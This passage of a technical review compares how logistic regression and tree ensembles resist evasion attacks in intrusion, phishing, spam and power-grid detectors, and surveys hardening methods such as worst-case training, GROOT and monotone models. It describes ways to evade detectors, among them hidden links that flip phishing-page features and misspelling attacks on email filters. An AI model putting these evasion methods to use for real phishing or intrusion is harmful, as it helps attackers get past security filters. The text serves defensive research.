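| Alhajjar and colleagues | NSL-KDD | 29 of about 120, with no size limit | Four search methods guided by a group of models that included the tree | Single tree, logistic regression and nine others | Evasion rate rose from 47% to 91–93% for the tree and fell from 38% to 14–37% for logistic regression |
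| Alhajjar and colleagues | UNSW-NB15 | 23 of 196, with no size limit | Same | Same | Evasion rate rose from 0.1% to 95–100% for the tree and from 2.5% to 72–91% for logistic regression |
| Zaro | Corrected CIC-IDS2017 | 42 of 82, up to about double at a budget of 0.2 | Exact search, among others | Forest, XGBoost, two neural networks | At least 99.8% of attack flows proven detectable by both tree ensembles |
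| Raj and colleagues | ACI-IoT-2023 | All 30, including ID and timestamp | Gradient attacks transferred from a neural network to the forest | Forest, two neural networks | Forest's accuracy fell from 99.98% to 26.8% at a budget of 0.01 |
| Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi | CICIDS2017 | 78, subject to validity rules | Transferred gradient attacks, HopSkipJump, ZOO | Forest, logistic regression, two neural networks | Under FGSM, forest's accuracy stuck at 80.49% while logistic regression's fell from 83% to 61% as the budget grew |
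| Han and colleagues | Kitsune and CIC-IDS2017 traffic | Packet timing and extra packets | Altered traffic, crafted without access to the detector's model | Single tree, logistic regression and four others | Similar evasion rates for the tree (31–70%) and logistic regression (37–71%) |

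## What do studies of phishing, spam and other security filters find?

Outside network traffic, researchers have tested logistic regression and tree ensembles on phishing pages, phishing emails and power-grid measurements. Logistic regression usually lost more of its detections than the ensembles did, but the strongest attacks on phishing pages and grid measurements defeated both kinds of model.

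### Changing a page or changing its features

A phishing detector's features include the length of a page's address and the share of its links that lead to other sites. Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022), in *SpacePhish*, distinguish three places where an attacker can interfere:

- **The page itself.** Any phisher can shorten the address or add hidden links.
- **The feature extraction.** An attacker with access to the detector could make it record a 40-character address as 20 characters long. The result must still pass the detector's checks for impossible values.
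- **The finished feature list.** An attacker who can alter the list just before the model reads it can enter anything, even an address length of zero.

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attacks that change features directly can be realistic, because an attacker who has taken over a device could tamper with a detector running on it. But an attacker with that much access could probably switch the detector off or change its verdict, so results from attacks that change the page itself are a better guide to ordinary phishing.

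An attacker who changes the page has less control over the features. *Raze to the Ground* (Montaruli, Demetrio and colleagues, 2023) explains how the detectors in *SpacePhish* calculate their features. One feature depends on the share of links, images and similar elements that come from other sites. It is +1 (phishing) if the share is above 30%, 0 (suspicious) if it is between 15% and 30%, and −1 (benign) if it is lower.

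Suppose a phishing page has nine external elements and three internal ones, so its external share is 75%. Adding 50 hidden internal links cuts the share to 9/62, or 14.5%, and the feature based on that share drops from +1 to −1. The same links flip a second feature, which is −1 when a page has at least as many internal elements as external ones.

If a logistic regression gives each of these features a weight of 0.75, the two flips lower its score by 3, which cuts a 95% probability of phishing to about 49%. In a random forest, the flips affect only the trees that test one of the two features.

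Most of the HTML features, which come from the page's code, have only two or three possible values, so an attacker can't make tiny changes to them.

### Simple changes to phishing pages

Apruzzese and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a random forest and a neural network on two collections of web pages. One, DeltaPhish, has 1,012 phishing pages and 5,511 legitimate ones. The other, their sample from Zenodo, has 2,000 of each. The full feature set included 35 features from the address and 22 from the HTML. They repeated every experiment 50 times with different training data.

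The study's attack that needs the least effort shortens the phishing page's address and adds hidden links, without any feedback from the detector. On the DeltaPhish dataset, it cut logistic regression's detection rate from 86% to 36%. The rates for the random forest and the neural network each fell from about 95% to about 80%.

Logistic regression missed more phishing pages than the forest, even though it also raised false alarms on more of the legitimate DeltaPhish pages (1.3%, compared with 0.1%). A stricter cutoff for labeling a page as phishing therefore doesn't explain the gap.

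On Zenodo, logistic regression again did badly, but the forest's detection rate did not change significantly (p = 0.22). The attack may still have affected the forest, but after 50 repetitions any effect was probably small.

Some blind changes made phishing pages easier to detect. A forest that used only address features caught 56% of the DeltaPhish phishing pages before the attack and about 84% after it. The attack shortened the addresses, and the forest was evidently more likely to classify shorter addresses as phishing.

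Montaruli and colleagues repeated the test on DeltaPhish with every model set to a false-positive rate of 1%. They changed only the HTML, not the addresses. The table gives detection rates for 100 phishing pages. In the "matched links" attack, the attacker knows the 15% threshold and adds just enough links to get below it.

| Features | Model | No attack | 50 hidden links | Matched links | Optimised changes |
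|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML only | Logistic regression | 72% | 51% | 53% | 0% |
| HTML only | Random forest | 95% | 90% | 79% | 0% |
| HTML only | Neural network | 81% | 33% | 78% | 0% |
| HTML and address | Logistic regression | 86% | 77% | 72% | 0% |
| HTML and address | Random forest | 97% | 96% | 90% | 0% |
| HTML and address | Neural network | 94% | 93% | 90% | 0% |

Both simple attacks reduced the forest's detection rate less than logistic regression's, but the difference was sometimes small. With HTML features only, the matched links lowered the forest's rate by 16 percentage points and logistic regression's by 19. The choice of pages may also have helped the forest, because the researchers picked pages that the best detector had already caught, and the forest had the highest detection rate.

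The two papers differ on how much damage hidden links do. Apruzzese and colleagues report that hidden links alone clearly defeated logistic regression on both datasets. In the later test, 50 links lowered its detection rate by only nine points when the model also used address features. This discrepancy is unexplained, and it makes the fall from 86% to 36% look like a less dependable measure of logistic regression's weakness.

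### An attacker who can see the score

The last column of the table shows the results when the attacker could query the detector and see its score. Montaruli and colleagues used 16 kinds of change that don't affect how a page looks or works. One replaces a form's suspicious link with a harmless placeholder and adds a script that restores the real link when the page loads. Another temporarily puts the site's domain name in the page title.

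The attack has two stages:

1. It tries 11 one-off changes in turn and keeps each one that lowers the score.
2. It then runs five rounds. In each round it tries five ways of adding links or similar elements, and keeps the best if it lowers the score.

This takes 36 queries, and about 30 were enough to reduce every detector's detection rate to 0%. After the first 11 queries, the forest with both kinds of features still caught 53% of the pages, while every other detector caught fewer than half. The forest may have been slightly harder to evade, but a difference of a few pages out of 100 could be chance.

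The search probably worked on the forest because it changes features by much more than ZOO's probes do. Changing a feature from +1 to −1 crosses every threshold between those values.

With all six detectors at 0%, the number of changes each page needed would be a better way to rank them.

### Changes made directly to the features

Apruzzese and colleagues also tested an attacker who could alter the finished feature list. This attacker defeated most of the detectors that used all the features, including those based on logistic regression. The exceptions were the forest on DeltaPhish, which withstood changes to the address features, and the forest and neural network on Zenodo, which withstood changes to the HTML features.

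The exceptions probably depend on whether a model could still detect phishing without the altered features. On DeltaPhish, a forest using only HTML features caught 94% of phishing pages, while one using only addresses caught 45%. Many of these pages are on hacked legitimate websites, so their addresses look normal. On Zenodo, a forest could catch 98% of phishing pages from the address alone.

Testing detectors by changing the features directly can also overstate their vulnerability. On DeltaPhish, changing the HTML features directly fooled every HTML-only detector on all the altered samples. The corresponding changes to real pages were much less effective.

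A phishing page that evades a detector must still fool a person. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, altered phishing pages in four ways to get them past a random forest, then included them in user studies with 470 participants. Pages with extra images, a new background or a visible password fooled people about as often as ordinary phishing pages did. People were significantly more likely to notice pages with added typos.

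### Misspelled phishing emails

If each word is a feature, a text filter has thousands of weak clues. As in the example with 101 features, logistic regression can spread its weight over many of them, while a single tree tests only a few per decision. A forest tests more words because its trees don't all test the same ones.

Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, represented each word as 100 numbers that reflect how people use it, and averaged these over the email to get 100 features. Every word therefore affects all 100 features, including the ones a tree tests. The detector ignores words it doesn't know, so misspelling "account" as "acc0unt" usually has the same effect as deleting it.

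An attack called DeepWordBug inserts, deletes, swaps or replaces letters, starting with the words that most affect the model's prediction. It succeeded on 97.29% of the emails it tried against logistic regression and 57.28% against a random forest. But these rates exclude phishing emails that the model already missed. Before the attack, logistic regression caught 88.96% of the phishing emails and the forest caught only 63.45%.

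The models' detection rates before the attack differ too much to rank the models by attack success rate alone. If a detector caught only the 10 most blatant of 100 phishing emails and the attacker couldn't disguise any of them, the attack's success rate would be 0%, yet 90 emails would get through.

The different starting points can't explain the whole gap between logistic regression and the forest, though. Out of 498 emails, logistic regression caught 443 and the forest caught 316, so both must have caught at least 261 of the same ones. The attack failed on 12 of the emails that logistic regression caught and on 135 of those that the forest caught. Among the emails that both models caught, the attack therefore fooled logistic regression on at least 95% and the forest on at most 69%.

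Results for a second version of the detectors, without spelling correction, support this. The two models had similar scores before the attack, 87.95% for logistic regression and 83.73% for the forest. DeepWordBug succeeded in 96.58% of its attempts against logistic regression and 60.19% against the forest.

The forest's advantage may come partly from how the attack works. DeepWordBug finds important words by tracking changes in the classifier's score, and a forest's score can stay the same when the features shift slightly. The attack also did poorly against a nearest-neighbour classifier, whose score doesn't change as long as all the closest training emails have the same label.

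The forest also looks less robust when measured by the share of words altered. With spelling correction, successful attacks changed 11% of an email's words on average for the forest and 22% for logistic regression. These averages exclude emails on which the attack failed, so they don't prove that fooling the forest takes smaller changes, but they suggest that some emails can get past it with only a few misspellings.

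### What spelling correction does to the comparison

DeepWordBug changed the text after the detector had cleaned it, much as an attacker inside a phishing-page detector might tamper with the feature extraction. Kulal and colleagues then ran the emails on which the attack had succeeded through the cleaning step and classified them again. The table shows how many of the 498 emails each model caught. The last column assumes that each model would still catch the emails on which the attack had failed.

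| Cleaning step | Model | Before attack | Under attack | After cleaning the altered emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Logistic regression | 438 | 15 | 82 |
| Basic | Random forest | 417 | 166 | 205 |
| With spelling correction | Logistic regression | 443 | 12 | 418 |
| With spelling correction | Random forest | 316 | 135 | 293 |

With spelling correction, the attack reduced logistic regression's detections by 25 and the forest's by 23, so the large difference between these losses almost disappeared. Logistic regression also caught far more of the altered emails overall.

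The result was different for TextBugger, an attack that also swaps letters for lookalikes. Spelling correction undid fewer of its changes, and logistic regression lost 183 detections while the forest lost 58. An attacker who chose misspellings to survive the correction might evade both models even more often.

TextBugger and an attack the researchers designed succeeded more often against logistic regression than against the forest in both versions of the detectors. Logistic regression appears far safer than the forest only under a fourth attack, Pruthi, which succeeded on 5.64% of attempts against logistic regression and 57.28% against the forest. But the forest's figures for Pruthi exactly match its figures for DeepWordBug, including the average number of queries. Pruthi needed more than 1,100 queries per email against every other model, compared with a reported 123 against the forest. This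 is probably a copying error, so the Pruthi comparison isn't usable.

### False readings from a power grid

Grid operators use sensors to identify what caused a sudden change in power flows. Bahwal, Kosut and Sankar (2024), in *An Adversarial Approach to Evaluating the Robustness of Event Identification Models*, trained logistic regression and boosted trees to distinguish the loss of a generator from a sudden drop in demand, called a load loss. They simulated 1,500 of these events on a model of South Carolina's grid with 95 sensors. The attacker could falsify readings from up to 20 sensors.

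Each boosted tree had only one split, so the model added up a separate contribution from each feature, as logistic regression does, except that each contribution changed in steps. In a deeper tree, crossing a threshold can also change which tests the input goes through next, so the results may not apply there.

The attack shifts the features until the model gives the wrong answer, converts the shifted features back into readings for the sensors it controls, and recalculates the features from all the sensors. If the model is right again, the attack repeats the process. Limits on the features keep the signals plausible. For example, the strength of a component can fall by at most 20% and rise to at most double its original value.

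For logistic regression, the attack takes the direction of each shift from the weights. For the boosted trees, it roughly estimates the slope for each feature by adding up the differences between the outputs on the two sides of every split on that feature.

An attacker who knew the model could bring the area under the ROC curve close to zero for both models by falsifying two or three sensors. This area is the chance that a model ranks a random event of one type above a random event of the other. Guessing gives 0.5, so a value near zero means the attacker had almost completely reversed the ranking.

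The conclusion that logistic regression is more susceptible comes from a second test, in which the attacker didn't know which model the operator used. Bahwal and colleagues attacked logistic regression with readings designed to fool the boosted trees, and the boosted trees with readings designed to fool logistic regression. The boosted trees held up better.

This test doesn't separate the strength of the models from the strength of the attacks. The attack stops changing features once it fools the model it was designed for. If logistic regression was easier to fool, the boosted trees would have faced smaller changes than logistic regression did. A fairer test would use the same readings on both models, crafted to fool a third model.

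### Can these results be combined?

The results mostly suggest that logistic regression is the more fragile model, but they include fewer independent tests than it seems. The two phishing-page papers use the same dataset, features and three kinds of model, so they are closer to one test than two. The email and grid experiments use different scores, and averaging a detection rate, an attack success rate and an area under a curve would be meaningless.

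These results are consistent with the earlier findings that single trees are easy to evade, because all the tree models here were ensembles. They are also consistent with Kantchelian's digit experiment, which used an exact search to find the smallest change that would fool each ensemble. None of the phishing or grid experiments used such a search. An ensemble could resist a fixed set of added links better than logistic regression and still be fooled by a smaller change.

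Other work on security filters doesn't fill this gap. The experiments with secure linear detectors for Android malware included no trees, and the Twitter-spam experiments of Chen, Wang and colleagues mainly concern making tree ensembles harder to evade. For phishing pages, researchers could search for the fewest permitted changes that get each page past each model. Many of the changes are on-or-off choices, so an exact search may be practical for logistic regression and perhaps for a small forest.

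## How can each model be made harder to evade?

Either model can be made harder to evade by training it to minimise its errors after an attacker has made the worst change to the data within a set limit, rather than its errors on the data as collected. For logistic regression, this adds one term to the loss formula. Trees are harder to train this way because the attacker's choices affect the score of every split that training considers.

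### The worst-case loss for logistic regression

Training adjusts a logistic regression's weights to minimise its loss, which for one example is

log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b)))

Here y is 1 for a malicious input and −1 for a benign one. The product y(w·x + b) is positive if the model classifies the example correctly, and the loss shrinks towards zero as the product grows.

By the same reasoning as in the distance formula, an attacker who can move every feature by up to e can lower the product by at most e‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The worst-case loss is therefore

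log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b) + e‖w‖₁))

This formula is exact as long as every feature can move by e, so training doesn't have to search for altered inputs. It is also convex in the weights and bias, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global. The expression inside the exponential is a linear function plus a sum of absolute values, both convex. Applying log(1 + exp(t)) keeps the result convex because that function is convex and increasing.

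The new term resembles an L1 penalty, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the total loss regardless of how well the model classifies the examples. But the effect of the new term depends on each example. The table assumes that e‖w‖₁ is 2.

| y(w·x + b) | Ordinary loss | Worst-case loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 2.13 | 1.43 |
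| −3 | 3.05 | 5.01 | 1.96 |

An attack barely increases the loss on examples that the model classifies correctly by a wide margin. If the model can classify every example correctly even under attack, scaling up all the weights pushes the worst-case loss towards zero, whereas an L1 penalty would keep the weights small.

In the earlier example with one strong feature and 100 weak ones, minimising the worst-case loss with a budget of 0.6 gives every weak feature a weight of exactly zero. The hardened model then makes the same decisions as the one-split tree, so it withstands small changes to every feature but not a large change to one.

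The extra term should therefore match the expected attacker. For an L1 budget of e, the term is e times the largest absolute weight, which favours weights of similar magnitude, like those of Sec-SVM. If each feature has its own limit eᵢ, the term is the sum of eᵢ|wᵢ|, and a feature that the attacker can't change adds nothing to it.

### Letting the attacker move before scoring a split

A robust tree algorithm scores each candidate split in three steps:

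1. Find the training examples that the attacker can move across the threshold.
2. Put each of them on whichever side makes the score worst.
3. Score the split with the examples in those positions.

It then chooses the split with the best worst-case score.

The eight files from the section on trees show the difference this makes. Splitting on feature A separates the labels perfectly, but the gap is narrow. Splitting on feature B puts benign file 4 with the malicious files but leaves a wide gap between the malicious files and the other benign ones. Suppose the attacker can change each feature of a malicious file by 0.05.

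| Split | Impurity with no attack | Files the attacker can move across | Worst-case impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at 0.50 | 0 | All four malicious files | 0.5 |
| B at 0.50 | 0.2 | None | 0.2 |

Ordinary training chooses A, while robust training chooses B. Worst-case scoring also stops a deeper tree from splitting on A to separate file 4 from the four malicious files, because the attacker can move all four to file 4's side.

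The attacker sometimes does best by moving some files left and others right. Suppose a split has six benign files and one malicious file fixed on the left, two benign files and one malicious file fixed on the right, and six malicious files that the attacker can move to either side. Impurity is highest when both sides have the same mix of labels, so the attacker sends five files left and one right, which makes each side half malicious.

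Trying every combination would be far too slow. If 20 examples lie close to a threshold, the attacker has about a million ways to arrange them, and training has to consider many thresholds.

### Faster ways to find the worst case

*Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* introduced a shortcut that checks only four arrangements: the attacker moves nothing, moves every nearby example to the left, moves them all to the right, or swaps the two sides.

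TREANT, a 2020 algorithm by Calzavara and others, has the user write rules for how an attacker can change each feature, assign each rule a cost, and set a total budget. It then uses a numerical solver to minimise the loss under attack. The user can describe an attacker in detail this way, but the number of possible attacks grows exponentially with the number of rules.

Vos and Verwer designed GROOT, which replaces the search with a formula. If only malicious examples can move, the number to send left is

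x = (L₀(R₁ + I₁) − L₁R₀) / (L₀ + R₀)

L₀ and L₁ are the numbers of benign and malicious examples fixed on the left, R₀ and R₁ are the same counts on the right, and I₁ is the number of malicious examples that can move. For the split above, the formula gives (6 × 7 − 1 × 2) / 8 = 5. The algorithm rounds the result and keeps it between 0 and I₁. A similar formula covers the case where benign examples can move too.

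Vos and Verwer compared the methods on 14 datasets, using trees up to four levels deep and an attacker who could move every feature by 0.1.

| Method | Average robust accuracy | Robust accuracy on Spambase |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tree | 55.9% | 34.0% |
| Four arrangements | 74.9% | 84.3% |
| TREANT | 76.6% | 83.7% |
| GROOT | 76.9% | 87.4% |

GROOT's average robust accuracy was 21 percentage points higher than the ordinary tree's. The gain was zero on two datasets and 53 points on Spambase. The attacker in this test could also alter benign inputs to make them look malicious, which few senders of ordinary email would want to do, so these scores are not evasion rates. GROOT also trained about a hundred times faster than TREANT on average, and up to a thousand times faster.

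Hardening sometimes makes trees less accurate on unaltered inputs. In *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, hardening a single tree raised its average L-infinity evasion distance on diabetes data from 0.060 to 0.203 but lowered its accuracy from 74.7% to 68.8%. On breast-cancer data, the distance rose from 0.173 to 0.463 and accuracy rose slightly.

### How close do these trees come to the best possible?

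All three algorithms choose one split at a time, which can fail badly. Suppose malicious inputs lie in two opposite corners of a square and benign inputs in the other two. No first split improves the score, so the algorithms have no basis for choosing one, even though a tree with three splits can separate the classes.

*Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2022) instead optimises all the splits at once. The method counts a training example as an error if the attacker can move it to any leaf with the wrong label, and uses a solver to search for the tree with the fewest errors. It found the right tree for the four-corner problem, while GROOT and TREANT did not.

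The faster methods did better on real data. GROOT's robust accuracy on the training data was usually within 5% of the optimum, and at worst about 13% below it. Most of the trees that the solver could prove optimal were at most two levels deep, so larger GROOT trees might fall further short.

Vos and Verwer also calculate a limit that applies to every kind of model. If an attacker can give a benign and a malicious example identical features, no model can classify both correctly under attack. The largest number of such pairs, using each example only once, is therefore a minimum number of errors. For the eight files, that number is one, because an attacker can make only the fourth benign file identical to a malicious file. No model can therefore get more than seven right under attack.

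The tree that splits on B and logistic regression trained on the worst-case loss both reach this limit. The regression gives A a weight of zero and puts its boundary at about B = 0.66.

### Hardened ensembles

Gerlach and colleagues compared eight training methods for tree ensembles on six datasets, tuning each for both ordinary and robust accuracy. The table shows their median results on card-fraud data, where the attacker could move each feature by 0.00015. Robust Boost is a boosting method that optimises for provable robustness.

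| Model | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 77% | 10% | 0.3 seconds |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 76% | 3% | 2.2 seconds |
| Forest with four arrangements | 76% | 73% | 2.2 seconds |
| GROOT forest | 77% | 76% | 2.5 seconds |
| Boosted trees with four arrangements | 74% | 41% | 3.1 seconds |
| Robust Boost | 78% | 78% | 47 minutes |

The GROOT forest gained 66 points of robust accuracy for about two extra seconds of training. Hardening may take unusually little computation when the perturbation budget is this small, since thresholds need to move very little to be out of the attacker's reach. On census data, the ordinary forest already had a robust accuracy of 84% and no method exceeded 85%, so tuning an ordinary model with robustness in mind may be enough on some datasets.

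Gerlach and colleagues also measured how long an exact search took to check each model's robustness. Hardened forests took 10 to 100 times as long to check as to train, which slows tuning for robustness because every candidate model must be checked. Boosted trees were usually faster to check than forests. TREANT forests took 48 minutes to train on only 351 radar readings and usually did not finish within two days on the three largest datasets.

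### Giving each feature its own cost

In all these experiments, the attacker can move every feature equally far. Chen and colleagues instead rate the cost of raising and of lowering each feature separately, as negligible, low, medium or high. The lower the cost, the further the attacker can move the feature in that direction during training. To find the worst case for a split, their algorithm takes the examples the attacker can move across it one at a time and puts each on whichever side worsens the score more.

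They tested this on tweets with links to scams or malware, using 25 features such as the number of servers a link passes through. A spammer can easily add hashtags, but it is hard to make the servers appear closer together because spammers often rely on hacked machines scattered around the world.

The last column of the table gives the average minimum cost of evasion. Each unit of change costs 1 for a feature in the negligible category, 2 in the low category and 4 in the medium category. High-cost changes are not allowed. The cost-aware budgets follow the order negligible, low, medium, high.

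| Training budget | Accuracy | False positives | Cost of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary boosted trees) | 99.4% | 0.9% | 0.010 |
| 0.03 for every feature | 96.6% | 5.5% | 0.080 |
| 0.05 for every feature | 94.5% | 7.3% | 0.133 |
| 0.08, 0.04, 0.02, 0 | 98.2% | 2.1% | 0.099 |
| 0.12, 0.06, 0.03, 0 | 96.5% | 4.1% | 0.106 |
| 0.32, 0.16, 0.08, 0 | 93.9% | 9.6% | 0.034 |

Chen and colleagues emphasise the model trained with budgets of 0.12, 0.06, 0.03 and 0, which cost 10.6 times as much to evade as the ordinary model. But the model with the next smaller budgets looks like a better choice, since it cost nearly as much to evade and raised half as many false alarms. The model with a uniform budget of 0.05 cost even more to evade but wrongly flagged 7.3% of benign tweets. Larger budgets did not always help, since the model with the largest cost-aware budgets in the table was less accurate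 and much cheaper to evade than the two cost-aware models above.

The comparison with the ordinary model is not entirely fair. The hardened models had 150 trees up to 24 levels deep, while the ordinary one had 30 trees up to eight levels deep. The hardened models also flagged more benign tweets, and a detector that labels inputs malicious more readily is harder to evade even without robust training.

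### Stopping attackers from gaining by adding content

Malware writers can often add content to a file more safely than they can remove it. A monotone model's maliciousness score never falls when a feature rises, so if every feature counts something in the file, whether suspicious or harmless, adding content cannot make the file look more benign.

For logistic regression, monotonicity requires every weight to be zero or positive. Minimizing the worst-case loss leads to the same rule when an attacker can raise features without limit, because any negative weight then makes that loss infinite.

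A tree is monotone if, at every split, every leaf on the higher side scores at least as high as every leaf on the lower side. Raising features then never lowers an input's score, because if the input reaches a different leaf, its new path first leaves the old one by taking the higher side of a split. A sum of monotone trees is also monotone, so the rule works for ensembles.

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, trained and tested a monotone detector on more than a million programs. It detected 62% of malware at a 1% false-positive rate. They report that this detection rate was about 13% lower than that of a regular classifier with unrestricted features. Microsoft's explanation of the method notes that an attacker can still evade such a model by removing suspicious content, but that may require rewriting the malware.

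The features must be monotone too. In the phishing example from the previous section, adding internal links lowered a page's share of external links, so a monotone model that used this share would still be easy to fool. The number of external links would be safer, since adding internal links doesn't change it. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) makes the same point about histograms, which record proportions. The paper also proves that, with suitably processed features, every robust classifier can be written as a monotone one.

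Part of the loss in accuracy comes from ignoring evidence that a file is benign. A designer can avoid some of this loss by not constraining features that are hard to fake, such as a valid digital signature from a trusted company.

### Retraining on altered attacks

A simpler defence adds altered attacks, with the correct labels, to the training data. Vitorino, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Robustness Benchmark for Enterprise Network Intrusion Detection*, tried this on four kinds of tree ensemble. They used 24 network-timing features from CICIDS2017 and added one altered copy of each malicious flow.

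Before retraining, all four models had F1 scores (which combine misses and false alarms) above 89%, but an attack of up to 15 rounds reduced these scores to below 0.1%. After retraining, three of the models detected more than 73% of malicious flows under attack, and the fourth detected about 60%. False-positive rates fell below 0.4%.

The same tool produced both the training examples and the test attacks, so the models may have learned to recognise that tool's changes. Some features describe the timing of the server's replies, which an attacker has little control over. Thompson and Suomalainen (2025) found in *GAOR* that similar retraining made intrusion detectors less accurate.

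Retraining does not guarantee resistance to changes missing from the training data. It made Kantchelian's boosted trees more resistant to changes in a few pixels but less resistant to changes spread across many. The worst-case loss for logistic regression avoids this problem within its perturbation budget because it accounts for every permitted change.

### What verification proves

Verification proves that no change within a budget alters a model's decision on a particular input. The exact distance calculations for logistic regression and single trees do this, while ensembles need an exact search or an approximation. A sound approximation never certifies an unsafe input, though it may fail to certify a safe one.

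A certificate for one input does not cover a slightly different input. *Beyond Robustness*, by Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, gives an example of a tree tested on two sets of ten points. Each point in the second set is close to one in the first, and the tree is 90% accurate on both. Its robust accuracy is 70% on the first set but only 40% on the second, where more points happen to lie near a threshold.

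Resilience has been proposed as a stricter measure than robustness. A model is robust on an input if it classifies the input correctly and no permitted attack changes its decision. It is resilient if, in addition, no permitted attack changes its decision on any nearby input. Suppose the decision changes at a threshold of 5, the attacker can move a feature by up to 0.75, and nearby inputs are those within 0.5. If the model correctly classifies an input at 6, it is robust there, because the attacker can lower the input only to 5.25. It is not resilient there, because the attacker can lower a nearby input at 5.5 to 4.75, which crosses the threshold.

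If the attack and the neighbourhood use the same distance measure, resilience is robustness with the two budgets added together, here 1.25. Resilience and robustness differ more when the attacker has other limits. In the experiments of Calzavara and colleagues, the attacker could change only one feature, but nearby inputs could differ in all of them.

Robust accuracy was sometimes much higher than resilience. One ordinary tree for diagnosing motor faults had 100% accuracy and 93.3% robust accuracy, but it was resilient on only about 40% of inputs. The 40% figure is a lower bound, but the true figure cannot be much higher, because the researchers found successful attacks near almost all the other inputs. For several ensembles hardened with TREANT, both robust accuracy and resilience were above 99% on the same data.

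Checking resilience is slow for ensembles. The analysis took about 16 minutes for 17 shallow trees on a dataset with eight features, and Calzavara and colleagues expect difficulties with datasets as large as those of handwritten digits. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) describes even stronger guarantees, which cover every possible input. Training one ensemble with such guarantees on the Twitter-spam data took three days.

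### Does a hardened tree overtake a hardened linear model?

The experiments above don't answer this question. The studies of robust splitting compare hardened trees with other trees, and the Sec-SVM experiments compare linear models with one another.

In theory, either model could be more robust after hardening. On the four-corner data, no linear model can classify all four corners correctly, even without an attack, but a robust tree can. On the data with one strong feature and 100 weak ones, the result depends on the attack budget. At a budget of 0.6, the hardened logistic regression and the one-split tree are both 95% accurate under attack. At 0.1, the weak features are still useful, and a logistic regression trained on the worst-case loss is about 99% accurate under attack, while the one-split tree stays at 95%. A deeper tree or an ensemble could use some of the weak features and narrow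 the gap.

Real security data probably contain both patterns. Researchers could compare the two models directly by training a logistic regression on the worst-case loss and a GROOT forest with the same limits on each feature, setting both to the same false-positive rate, and measuring their exact evasion distances. The Twitter-spam data would suit this test because their features already have cost estimates. Computing the exact distance would be easy for logistic regression and could be practical for a modest-sized forest.
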